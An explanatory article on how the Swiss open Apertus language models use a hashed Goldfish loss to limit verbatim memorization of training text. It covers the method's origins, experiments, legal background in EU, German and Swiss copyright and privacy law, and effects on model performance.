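# Goldfish loss in Apertus: how the Swiss open language model limits memorization of its training text

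## Why did the makers of Apertus want to limit memorization?

Apertus is a family of large language models that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both models trained on 15 trillion tokens in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and roughly 40% of it is not English. Most developers of "open" models publish only the weights, which are the finished parameters. The Apertus release also includes intermediate checkpoints, training code, evaluation suites and the scripts that rebuild the training data, according to the project's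 technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

The team trained both Apertus models with a variant of Goldfish loss, a training objective that skips about one token in fifty to keep the models from learning long passages word for word.

### How training text ends up in a model

*Das Training von KI-Sprachmodellen mit fremden Inhalten und Daten aus rechtlicher Sicht* (2025), a legal assessment by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi, two lawyers at the Swiss firm VISCHER, explains language-model training for non-specialists. The model's parameters start at random values. The model receives the beginning of a text and computes a score for every token that might come next. The training program compares those scores with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given a better answer. It repeats this across the whole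 training set.

Language models are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, or standard loss. For each token, the penalty is −log P(actual token | all tokens before it). If the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69, and at 99% it is about 0.01. Giving probability to other tokens does not reduce the penalty, even if they would make a good paraphrase. When the same passage appears many times in the training text, the surest way to get a low penalty is to predict it exactly, so training gradually shifts the parameters towards doing that.

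Verbatim memorization means that a model, given the beginning of a training passage, continues it word for word. Rosenthal and Veraldi give the harmless example of the proverb about the apple that does not fall far from the tree. Developers try to prevent other cases by removing duplicate documents before training, but popular texts appear in many different documents, and the two lawyers doubt that anyone can prevent memorization completely. They also distinguish verbatim memorization from memorization of content, which goldfish loss does not address. A model that cannot recite a page of Harry Potter might still write a new story with the right characters and places.

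Researchers usually test for verbatim memorization by cutting a training passage in two. They prompt the model with the first part, the prefix, and compare its continuation with the second part, the suffix. The strictest comparison is exact match, which fails if even one comma differs. Rouge-L is less strict. It is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that the output and the suffix share, in order but not necessarily adjacent, divided by the length of the suffix. Suppose the suffix is "the cat sat on the mat", the output is "the cat lay on a mat", and each word is one token. The longest shared sequence is "the cat on mat", four tokens out of six, so Rouge-L is 0.67, although the output fails exact match.

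The Apertus team used prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens and suffixes of 500. At that length, two unrelated pages of literature share enough common words to score about 0.18, so the baseline is 0.18 rather than zero. Rosenthal and Veraldi note that there is no generally valid threshold for memorization, which matters when a court has to decide whether a model "contains" a text.

### Copyright and privacy

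When they introduce Goldfish loss, Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that a model may infringe copyright if it recites protected text and may expose somebody if it recites personal information. In the appendix on Goldfish loss, they argue for the method on copyright grounds. They say they have dealt with privacy elsewhere, by removing personal data from the training text.

The team removed only a few kinds of personal data from the training text. They used search patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses and IBANs (international bank account numbers), and replaced each with a neutral marker. They left code and mathematics data alone because the patterns too often matched strings there that only look like personal data. Names, home addresses and medical details remain in the text because they have no fixed format for a pattern to match. Goldfish loss presumably gives some protection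 when such a detail is in a long passage that the training data repeats, but much less when many pages state the same fact in different words.

The Apertus team also filtered the training data for copyright reasons, more strictly than is usual. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. Developers who honour these files at all normally apply the version that was in place on the day of the crawl. The Apertus team took the million English and the million non-English domains that contribute the most text, fetched their robots.txt files as of January 2025, and checked whether they blocked any of a list of AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. If they did, the team deleted the blocked content from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

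Much protected text still gets into the training data. The policy is opt-out, so the team treated a site as usable if they could not find a robots.txt file. A publisher's block also covers only its own site, not long quotations or pirated copies elsewhere. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the remaining data "permissive content", which seems generous for web text whose owners have merely not objected. As Rosenthal and Veraldi point out, an online magazine may be free to read and still be under copyright. If protected works are in the training data, the developers also need a way to keep the model from reproducing them.

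### Why not fix it afterwards?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues reject three ways of dealing with memorized text after training a model in the ordinary way.

Output filters block known passages as the model generates them, but the memorized text remains in the parameters. Unlearning methods try to remove it, but they work case by case, require knowing which texts to remove, and can damage the model's other abilities. Goldfish loss applies to all the training text, so nobody has to identify particular texts first. A third option is to train the model further so that it refuses to reproduce memorized text. Researchers have repeatedly undone safeguards added after pretraining, in both commercial and open models.

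These objections matter more for Apertus than for a model that a company runs as a service. Such a company can put a filter between the model and every user and update it quickly. Apertus's weights are public, so whoever downloads them decides whether to run a filter, but any protection from pretraining is part of every copy.

The permanence of a training-time measure is also the main argument against relying on it alone. The team had to fix the masking rate and the rest of the recipe before the large training runs, based on evidence from much smaller models. If the choice leaves a gap, the developers cannot patch the objective and would have to train again. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main run of the 70B model at around 6 million GPU hours, and estimate that a repeat would take some 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. An engineer can fix a faulty filter without retraining the model. Permanence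 is therefore a good reason to act early as well as later, but a weaker reason to do without later measures.

### What the law asks for

EPFL's announcement, *Apertus*, lists Swiss data protection law, Swiss copyright law and the transparency duties of the EU AI Act as rules that the developers took into account. None of these rules mentions Goldfish loss or anything like it. How far they require developers to limit memorization is disputed, and the answer has been changing.

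The AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A Code of Practice, which providers may choose to sign, spells out what that involves. Under its third draft, signatories would have had to make "reasonable efforts" to keep a model from memorizing protected text to the point of repeatedly producing infringing output, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. The final copyright chapter, which Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) presented as chairs of the working group in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, dropped that measure. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, noted the change and quoted the replacement, a commitment to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing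 manner. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* explains that developers of open-source models must also tell users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited.

The final Code therefore concerns what a model outputs. A provider could sign it even if its model had memorized many novels, as long as something reliably kept the model from reproducing them. Goldfish loss is one possible safeguard, and developers who release their model's weights have few others.

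A German court went further two months after the release of Apertus. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in large part in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages but dismissed a claim about wrongly attributed, altered lyrics, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* interprets the ruling to mean that copyright law permits neither storing the lyrics in the model's parameters nor reproducing them in its answers.

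If that holds, an output filter does not solve the problem, because the copy inside the model is already unlawful. This is close to the Apertus team's objection to filters, although the ruling came too late to have influenced them. The ruling prescribes no training method and covers only those nine lyrics. It is also not final. As of September 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The law firm Härting, in *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, was surprised that the court did not refer the case to the European Court of Justice. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the European Court of Justice is due to clarify the same questions of interpretation in a Hungarian case, C-250/25.

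Rosenthal and Veraldi had come to nearly the opposite conclusion under Swiss law in February 2025. They did their analysis in connection with a project of the ETH AI Center, and the Apertus report lists both men as advisors, so they are not outside observers. They argue that copyright reserves to the author the uses that let people enjoy the work. Training breaks a text into tokens and spreads what it extracts over billions of parameters, where nobody can read it. Even a memorized passage appears only in combination with a suitable prompt, and they regard the prompt as an ingredient, like one half of a two-component glue. The Munich judges, applying German law, took memorization in the parameters to be a reproduction. Better measurements will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a memorized text is.

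The two lawyers also think that even if training does count as a use of the work, the Swiss exception for scientific research usually covers it. VISCHER's *AI training* (2025), their English summary, adds that this exception extends to commercial research and, unlike EU law, gives owners no right to opt out. The exception does not apply to computer programs. On this view, even memorization does not rule out training, and the Apertus team's robots.txt filter goes beyond what Swiss copyright law requires. Techniques against memorization help only with the separate exception for internal use, which does not allow anyone to copy a commercially available work in full.

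A passage that the model reproduces in its output can still infringe copyright. In October 2025 slides published by Lib4RI, a Swiss research library, Rosenthal called training on publicly available works permissible in principle as long as the works do not appear in the output, and described this condition as "no memorisation". Swiss courts had not ruled on training when the two lawyers wrote, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *FAQ AI and copyrights* describes whether copyright law applies to training as "still being debated".

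VISCHER is similarly relaxed about data protection. It argues that models mostly memorize personal facts that many sources repeat. These are usually facts about public figures, and a public interest will normally justify memorizing them. Details about other people are absorbed into general statistics. This argument rests on what usually happens, so it offers little to a private person whose details a model does memorize.

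### What the project tells its users

For personal data, the developers also plan to rely on a later measure, an output filter. In the model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, they invite requests to remove personal information and copyrighted content, and say that the filter will reflect the deletion requests they have received, but that none is available yet. The terms of use, quoted by a participant in the thread *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, describe the filter as a file of hash values (short fingerprints of the strings to remove) and strongly advise users to download and apply it every six months. The terms also make each user independently responsible for personal data that the model generates.

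The project changed its public description of Apertus during 2026. In June, its website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, had a passage headed "Compliant at Scale", which described Apertus as built to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act and stated that the model "prevents memorization". By November, the heading in Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* was "Responsible at Scale", and the passage described techniques to respect opt-outs, remove personal data and prevent memorization, but no longer mentioned the AI Act. The abstract of the technical report changed similarly. The 2025 version named "data compliance" as one of the shortcomings of existing open models, and the version that Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, in *Apertus*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026 has "data responsibility" instead. Both abstracts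 claim that Goldfish loss strongly suppresses verbatim recall while the model keeps its performance on other tasks.

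## How does Goldfish loss work, and where did it come from?

The Apertus team adapted Goldfish loss from earlier work. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, by Hans, Wen and colleagues, introduced the method in June 2024, a little over a year before the release of Apertus. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Maryland and one worked in Tübingen. They presented the paper at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

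Researchers had left tokens out of the loss before Goldfish loss. When Meta trained its Llama 2 models to answer questions, it left out the question's tokens so the models learned to write only answers. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, call this loss masking and note that Meta's paper mentions it only in passing. Other researchers had skipped tokens to make training more efficient or to concentrate it on the most useful ones. The closest precedent comes from image generation, where researchers removed many patches from each training image, which kept the model from memorizing it. Hans and colleagues instead keep the text whole, so the model reads every token, but they leave some tokens out when computing the loss.

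### One training step

Standard loss averages the penalty −log P over all the tokens of a text. Goldfish loss puts a switch in front of each penalty:

Loss(θ) = −(1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, θ denotes the model's parameters, and P is the probability the model assigns to xᵢ given all the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other. Dividing by |G|, the number of unmasked tokens, keeps the loss an average. If every Gᵢ is 1, the formula is the standard loss. The masking rate is 1/k, so k = 4 masks about a quarter of the tokens.

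Suppose each word in the sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge for repairs" is one token, and the mask covers "to" and "bridge". The model reads the whole sentence and computes a prediction at every position, as it would under standard loss. The training program then ignores the predictions for "to" and "bridge", averages the other penalties and adjusts the parameters. This step therefore doesn't train the model to predict "bridge" after "close the old". But "bridge" remains in the context when the model predicts "for", so the model can still learn what tends to follow it.

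Suppose someone prompts the trained model with the opening of the sentence. The model will probably get "to" right, because English leaves little choice there and the training data contains thousands of similar sentences. "Bridge" is harder to predict, since a council might just as well close an old library. If the model writes "library", its text no longer matches the training passage, and it is less likely to reproduce the rest.

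### Which tokens to mask

A gap protects a passage only if it is in the same place every time the passage appears. Suppose that two news sites carry the sentence about the bridge. Page A opens with it, and page B puts the words "Local news" in front. Hans and colleagues compare three kinds of mask, which with k = 4 might treat the two pages like this:

| Mask | Masked on page A | Masked on page B | Masked on both |
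|---|---|---|---|
| Static (every fourth token) | on, the, repairs | council, to, bridge | none |
| Random (each token with probability 1/4) | voted, old, for | Tuesday, repairs | none |
| Hashed (h = 3) | to, bridge | to, bridge | to, bridge |

With a static mask, which tokens are withheld depends on their position, counted from the start of the training sequence. The two extra words on page B shift the count, so the model trains on every word in page B that was withheld in page A.

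A random mask has the same defect, and it gets worse with repetition. The chance that the mask hides a given token on both pages is 1 in 16, and on all five of five pages it is 1 in 1,024. If a 256-token passage appears five times, the chance that the model has trained on every token at least once is better than three in four.

A model can learn to reproduce a text without seeing all of it together. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that models fine-tuned only on short overlapping fragments of a text can complete it word for word.

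The hashed mask solves this by using the preceding text to decide whether to mask each token. A hash function turns the h tokens before it into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the number is below 1/k, the program masks the token. "Close the old" comes before "bridge" on both pages, so the program makes the same decision about "bridge" each time. The decisions can differ only for the first three words of the sentence, because their context on page B includes words from the heading. The Goldfish loss paper also recommends normalizing the text first, so that an invisible character such as a soft hyphen does not change the hash.

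The hash context width h must be chosen carefully, because a hashed mask withholds the last token of a fixed 1/k of all sequences of h + 1 tokens, everywhere in the training data. An example from the Goldfish loss paper is "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power", with h = 7. If the hash of the first seven words falls below 1/k, the model never trains on predicting "Power" after them, however many pages mention the department. Longer sequences recur much less often, so a larger h reduces this problem.

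If h is too large, there are too few tokens to hash at the start of a document. The hash also becomes more sensitive to small edits, since one changed word alters the input for the next h decisions. Hans and colleagues chose h = 13. Other researchers already treated a shared run of 13 tokens as a sign that test questions had leaked into training data, so a model has little legitimate need to memorize such runs.

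The choice of mask mattered less in practice than the argument for hashing implies. In the paper's comparison, random masks gave only slightly worse memorization scores than hashed ones at the same k, even though the model saw each test document 50 times. Those copies were identical, so the comparison did not cover the case the team designed the hash for, in which the same article appears on pages with different layouts.

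### Why a few gaps are enough

The paper has a toy calculation. Assume that a model trained with standard loss gives each next token of a memorized passage a probability of p = 0.999. It then reproduces 256 tokens without a mistake with probability 0.999²⁵⁶, or 77.4%. With Goldfish loss and k = 3, a third of the tokens are gaps, and the model has to guess them from its general knowledge of language. Assume that it guesses right with probability q = 0.95. The chance of a perfect copy is now

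p^(2n/3) · q^(n/3), with n = 256,

which comes to 1.06%.

The chance of an error grows with each token, so Goldfish loss protects short passages much less than long ones. Under the same assumptions, the model reproduces a 16-token passage intact 98.4% of the time with standard loss and 75.3% with Goldfish loss. The result also depends on q. If the model guesses only half of the masked tokens correctly, it reproduces the same passage only about 2.5% of the time. Real text mixes easily guessed tokens, like "to" above, with harder ones, like "bridge", and a single masked name or number may protect a passage better than a dozen masked prepositions.

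### The original experiments

Hans and colleagues first tried to make a model memorize as much as possible. They further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 100 Wikipedia articles, each about 2,000 tokens long, going through the set 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with standard loss, and none with Goldfish loss at k = 4. The Goldfish model still retained fragments, and the sequences its output shared with the originals were about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles.

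A model trained with Goldfish loss can still leak paraphrases of its training text. On BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, its continuations scored 75%, against 97% with standard loss and 5% for an untrained control.

The second experiment was closer to ordinary pretraining. The team trained models with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text, and scattered 50 copies of each of 2,000 Wikipedia documents through the data. For k = 3 and k = 4, the models' Rouge-L scores on these documents mostly overlapped with the scores of a control model that had never trained on them.

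To see whether the gaps were really responsible, the authors recorded where each model's output first departed from the original:

| k | Static: documents that diverged (of 2,000) | Static: first divergence at a masked token | Hashed: documents that diverged (of 2,000) | Hashed: first divergence at a masked token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,999 | 94.1% | 2,000 | 77.6% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 92.5% | 2,000 | 81.4% |
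| 8 | 2,000 | 61.7% | 2,000 | 74.3% |
| 32 | 1,983 | 73.7% | 1,992 | 50.0% |
| 128 | 1,932 | 51.1% | 1,937 | 40.8% |

At k = 128, the mask covers fewer than 1% of the tokens, so if outputs diverged from the training text at random places, fewer than 1% of the divergences would fall on a masked token. With hashed masks, 41% did, so masking clearly does cause divergence. In the other 59%, the model failed to reproduce a token it had trained on. Small models memorize text imperfectly anyway, and the table has no row for standard loss, so it doesn't show how many documents would diverge without a mask. A larger model that memorizes better would presumably make fewer of these errors, and a larger share of its divergences would then fall on masked tokens.

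Goldfish loss makes training less efficient, because only a fraction 1 − 1/k of the tokens that the model reads count towards the loss. After the same amount of text, Goldfish models did somewhat worse than standard models on unseen web text, but they matched them after training on the same number of scored tokens. With k = 4, that took 26.7 billion input tokens instead of 20 billion, a third more. A developer can process the extra text by training for more steps or by putting more text into each step. On common benchmarks, Goldfish and standard models showed no systematic difference.

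### What it does not prevent

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the model trained on it. The simplest test checks whether the model's loss on the text is suspiciously low. A more sensitive test divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, which corrects for texts that are easy to predict anyway. Hans and colleagues ran both tests on 2,000 documents from the training data and 2,000 others, with the threshold set so that only 0.1% of the unseen documents were wrongly flagged. The simple test caught 97.6% of the training documents under standard loss but only 8.5% under goldfish loss with k = 4. The zlib test still caught 88.5% with k = 4 and 69.5% with k = 3. Most tokens in a document still count towards the loss and leave a trace, which helps publishers who want to show that a developer used their articles.

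The Goldfish loss paper also tests a stronger extraction method, beam search. The standard tests take the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several candidate continuations, 30 in this experiment, and prefers the one that is most probable as a whole. If one candidate contains the right token at a gap, the memorized words after it raise that candidate above the rest. With k = 3, the model still resisted extraction. At larger k, beam search recovered more text than the standard method, and the difference grew with k. The paper calls this a very strong attack because it requires control over how the model generates text, which anyone who downloads an open model has.

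"Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!" also acknowledges that near-duplicates may leak if the mask falls differently on each version, and that the method comes with no formal guarantee.

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any single training example changes the model's behaviour very little. Developers achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the parameters and by adding random noise, which takes a lot of computation and can make the model worse. The guarantee also weakens for documents that appear many times, which are the ones models memorize best. Goldfish loss masks every identical copy in the same way, and it still worked after 100 repetitions. This result is evidence rather than proof, but it covers repeated documents, the case that matters most in copyright.

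### Later tests

Larger models memorize more, and in 2024 nobody had tried Goldfish loss on a model with tens of billions of parameters. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested it at that scale, using a training framework that two of the original Goldfish loss authors had built. The study continued training finished Llama models on Wikipedia articles and counted an article as memorized if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. After six passes with standard loss, models of up to 13 billion parameters had memorized fewer than 1% of the articles on average, while the 70B version of Llama 3.1 had memorized 67%. The 70B models memorized roughly 5% after a single pass, so removing duplicates would not have prevented this. With Goldfish loss, memorization at 70 and 405 billion parameters fell to about the rate for articles left out of this training.

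This settles the question of scale only for a very heavy mask, because the researchers used k = 2, which masks about 25 of those last 50 tokens.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich and EPFL tested a much lighter version of Goldfish loss on smaller models. Their settings, k = 50 and h = 50, are the ones that Hernández-Cano and colleagues used for Apertus. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. They mixed 8,192-token excerpts from out-of-copyright books into the data, with a separate group of 500 excerpts for each number of repetitions, up to 128. Given 50 tokens from the start of an excerpt repeated 128 times in its training data, the 8B model with standard loss reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without an error in 248 of the 500 cases.

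On suffixes of 500 tokens, the same model scored above 0.95 on Rouge-L for most excerpts it had seen 128 times. The Goldfish models stayed below 0.4, though still above the 0.18 that unrelated texts score. The test was demanding because the team prompted with the beginning of each excerpt, where they had found recall to be strongest. Scores still rose slightly with model size and repetition.

Xu and colleagues also report that the 8B Goldfish model did better than its standard counterpart on most benchmarks, and take this as a sign that the method can improve a model. That seems optimistic, because the 1B Goldfish model did worse on some of the same benchmarks and the comparison appears to rest on one training run per model. It is safer to conclude that masking 2% of the tokens did no visible harm.

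The trade-off is clearer at higher masking rates. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) compares TokenSwap, a method applied only when a finished model generates text, with the Goldfish loss models that Hans and colleagues had released with k = 3, 4 and 32. Models with smaller k memorized less but predicted ordinary text worse. TokenSwap matched or beat Goldfish loss on every measure of memorization, and predicted ordinary text better than the models with k = 3 and k = 4. However, the user of an open model can switch TokenSwap off, as they can an output filter.

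Goldfish loss can also be used with other methods of limiting memorization. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 3B Llama model and got the least memorization by combining Goldfish loss with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters. The advantage over Goldfish loss alone was clearest when the fine-tuning data contained duplicates.

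The least favourable results for Goldfish loss concern short strings. In *Surprise Masking*, a paper from OpenAI, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) compared Goldfish loss with their own method, which masks passages to which a public reference model assigns low probability. They fine-tuned a 20B model on code containing 100 invented private values, such as account numbers and recovery codes, and repeated each value 100 times. An attacker who knew the first three quarters of each value and had 128 tries could recover 66% of the values after ordinary training, and 2% after the strongest version of Surprise Masking. Goldfish loss also reduced the leaks, but it substantially reduced the model's coding ability.

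In a second test, the unwanted content was the personal habits of ten invented programmers, such as putting a semicolon after every statement. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model showed the habit in 23.6% of tasks and solved 35% of the coding problems. With Goldfish loss at k = 3, it showed the habit in 19.8% and solved 17%. With Surprise Masking, it showed the habit in 1.3% and solved 38%. The Goldfish numbers are rough because they come from a single run, but the mechanism makes a weak result likely. Goldfish loss decides whether to mask a token by hashing the tokens before it. For a short code or a stray semicolon, those tokens are mostly the surrounding program, which changes from file to file, so the string is masked in some files but not others.

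If developers know where the sensitive text is, they can mask only that text. Kosireddy and Lucas inserted an invented email signature into 100 emails and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on the collection. When prompted with the start of the signature, the model always completed it after ordinary training but never did after training with the signature's tokens masked. Finding such text is feasible in a company's email archive but much harder in 15 trillion tokens of web text.

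## What did Apertus change, and what did it cost in performance?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the hashed mask of the original Goldfish loss but changed its two main settings. They cut the masking rate from one token in three or four to one in fifty (k = 50) and widened the hash context from 13 tokens to 50 (h = 50).

The lower masking rate greatly reduces the extra training needed to match a standard model. In the original experiments, Goldfish models caught up with standard ones once they had trained on the same number of scored tokens. Apertus's training left about 0.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens unscored. If the same rule holds at that scale, training on about 2% more text would make up for them. For the 70B model, that would take about 120,000 GPU hours on top of 6 million. With k = 4, the team would have needed another 5 trillion tokens and 2 million GPU hours.

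The wider hash context interferes less with common phrases, because a run of 50 tokens rarely recurs unless somebody copied it. However, it also makes the mask more sensitive to edits. If two versions of a text differ at least once in every 50 tokens, their masks are unrelated, so only about one token in 2,500 is masked in both.

The Apertus team refer to Yixuan Xu's EPFL master's thesis, *Quantifying Training Data Retention in Large Language Models* (2025), for their choice of settings. Their report gives the values they adopted but not the results for the alternatives, so it doesn't show whether k = 25 or k = 100 would have done nearly as well. The thesis compares extreme repetition of book excerpts with a sparser mix of excerpts and other text. It also finds that when a model cannot retrieve a passage, because of a method like Goldfish loss or because it saw the passage too rarely, it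 tends to produce repetitive, poorer text, a side effect that multiple-choice benchmarks would not detect.

### The masking algorithm

The Apertus report includes pseudocode for the masks. The program first fills a table with M random numbers between 0 and 1. It then processes each training sequence in four steps:

1. It slides a window of 50 tokens along the sequence, one token at a time.
2. It multiplies the ID numbers of the tokens in the window and takes the remainder after dividing by M. This remainder is the hash.
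3. It looks up the number stored at that place in the table.
4. If the number is below 1/k, or 0.02, it masks the last token of the window.

In a toy version with windows of three tokens and M = 11, suppose the tokens have the IDs 4, 7 and 5. Their product is 140, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11. If entry 8 of the table is 0.013, the program masks the third token. The original method computed the masks during the training step. To save time, the Apertus team computed them during data loading instead, and the same tokens are masked.

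In this pseudocode, the window includes the token that the program may mask. Hans and colleagues had described hashing only the preceding tokens, so after "close the old" the program would mask either every possible next word or none. The Apertus version can mask "bridge" after those words and still train the model on "library". This makes no difference for exact copies of a passage, because identical windows always give identical masks. The effect on other text is probably tiny, since the same 49 tokens rarely occur with two different endings.

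The program also needs a full window before it can mask anything, so it never masks the first 49 tokens of a training sequence. Sequences were 4,096 tokens long for most of pretraining, so this exempted about 1.2% of the text and lowered the actual masking rate from 2% to 1.98%.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the mask in two incompatible ways. In their main text, they write that it is "randomly sampled for each batch during training", which would put the gaps in different places each time a passage appeared. In their pseudocode, only the table is random, and the program fills it once, so the same 50 tokens always lead to the same decision. The team also calls the hashing deterministic when discussing failures, so the sentence in the main text is probably loosely worded. The training code is public, so others can check this point and the position of the window.

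### What a 2% mask can protect

Apertus's masking rate changes the numbers in the original paper's toy calculation, where p = 0.999 is the chance that the model correctly reproduces a token it has memorized and q is the chance that it guesses a masked one. The table treats the masking decisions as independent and averages over all the ways the mask might fall:

| Length of passage | Average number of masked tokens | Chance of no masked token | Exact copy, standard loss | Exact copy, k = 50, q = 0.95 | Exact copy, k = 50, q = 0.5 |
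|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.4 | 67% | 98% | 96% | 80% |
| 50 tokens | 1 | 36% | 95% | 91% | 58% |
| 200 tokens | 4 | 1.8% | 82% | 67% | 11% |
| 500 tokens | 10 | 0.004% | 61% | 37% | 0.4% |

For a 500-token passage with exactly ten masked tokens, the last figure would be 0.06%. The average is higher because some passages happen to have only five or six.

A page of a novel is therefore almost certain to contain gaps, and if the masked words are hard to guess, the model is very unlikely to guess them all. But a 50-token passage has no gap in more than a third of cases, whereas with k = 4, even a 20-token string has only a 0.3% chance of having none. With the lighter mask, gaps are 50 tokens apart on average, and the longest stretch without one in a 500-token passage is typically well over 100 tokens. A model might therefore reproduce a paragraph even if it can't recite the whole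 page.

Short personal data gets little protection. In two thirds of cases, no token in a 20-token postal address is masked. If a house number is masked, the model is unlikely to guess it, but it may still learn the number from another page, where different words before the address can change which tokens are masked.

Song lyrics are also a difficult case. A whole song of 300 tokens contains about six masked tokens, but a chorus of 40 tokens has a 45% chance of containing none. Rhyme and metre make many of the masked words easier to guess, and when the chorus repeats, the model can copy it from its earlier output. Lyrics websites add different headings and line breaks, so the masks can fall on different words in different copies of a song. A 2% mask therefore gives the least protection to texts like the songs in the Munich case.

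### The same models with and without Goldfish loss

The best evidence on how Goldfish loss affects performance comes from the *Positional Fragility* experiment, which used pairs of Llama-style models, one trained with standard loss and one with Apertus's Goldfish settings. Only 0.34% of the 13-token sequences in the test excerpts also occurred in the surrounding web text, so the number of repetitions was well controlled.

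The recall scores from that experiment give a rough estimate of q. If the 8B Goldfish model had remembered the unmasked tokens perfectly and guessed 95% of the masked ones, it would have copied about 60% of the 500-token suffixes exactly, and its average Rouge-L score would have been at least 0.67. The actual score stayed below 0.4. Assuming perfect recall of the unmasked tokens, q was at most about 0.87, so words in old novels seem to be harder to guess than the original paper's example assumed.

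The next table shows the same models' performance. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers, next to the percentage expected from random guessing. For HellaSwag and the two ARC tests, the scores are adjusted for answer length.

| Test | Guessing | 1B standard | 1B Goldfish | 3B standard | 3B Goldfish | 8B standard | 8B Goldfish |
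|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 18.71 | 18.96 | 15.42 | 15.01 | 13.15 | 12.44 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 65.7 | 66.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 35.2 | 32.3 | 40.4 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| PIQA | 50 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 75.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 53.9 | 53.4 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
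| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 21.8 | 19.0 | 21.9 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 20.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 27.0 |

On MMLU, a test of school and university knowledge with four answer choices, all six models score close to the 25% that guessing would give, so these scores should not count as evidence that Goldfish loss may even improve a model. The same is true of CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five answers would give 20%. Over the five remaining benchmarks, Goldfish loss lowers the average by 0.6 points at 1B and raises it by 0.1 points at 3B and 0.8 at 8B. Perplexity follows a similar pattern, from slightly worse at 1B to about 5% better at 8B.

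That pattern would fit a real benefit that grows with model size. Larger models memorize more, so they would gain more from a training objective that keeps them from using capacity on it. But the pattern could also be chance, since each model seems to have been trained only once, and two runs of the same recipe with different random starting values also differ somewhat. The largest drop, for the 1B model on ARC-Challenge, is 34 questions out of 1,172.

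Even a real benefit might not carry over to Apertus, because the experiment's training data was unusually repetitive. The excerpts that appeared 128 times account for about half a billion of the 83 billion tokens. Some of a standard model's training could be wasted on those excerpts, which would not happen with cleaner data.

The experiment makes a large drop in performance unlikely for models of this size and training length. However, Apertus 8B trained on about 180 times as much text, and its instruction-tuned version answers 60.9% of MMLU questions correctly. The models in the experiment score at the level of guessing, so they can't show whether masking makes a well-trained model less knowledgeable. One reason to expect that it doesn't is that a fact usually appears in many contexts, each with its own mask, so the model has many chances to learn it.

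### Comparisons that change too much at once

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tested their whole training recipe, and those results look better for Apertus. After 100 billion tokens, a 3B model trained with the new recipe had a training loss of 1.843, against 1.906 for a conventional model. This comparison is less informative about Goldfish loss, because the new model also had a different activation function (xIELU, part of the arithmetic inside each layer), a different optimizer (AdEMAMix, the procedure that updates the parameters), extra normalization and a new learning-rate schedule.

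The team had tested several of these changes separately on a 1.5B model, where the optimizer alone lowered the loss by 0.035 and the activation function by 0.040. Together, these two changes would more than account for the 0.063 gain at 3B. The results of the separate tests don't include Goldfish loss, so it could have helped or hurt slightly without anyone noticing.

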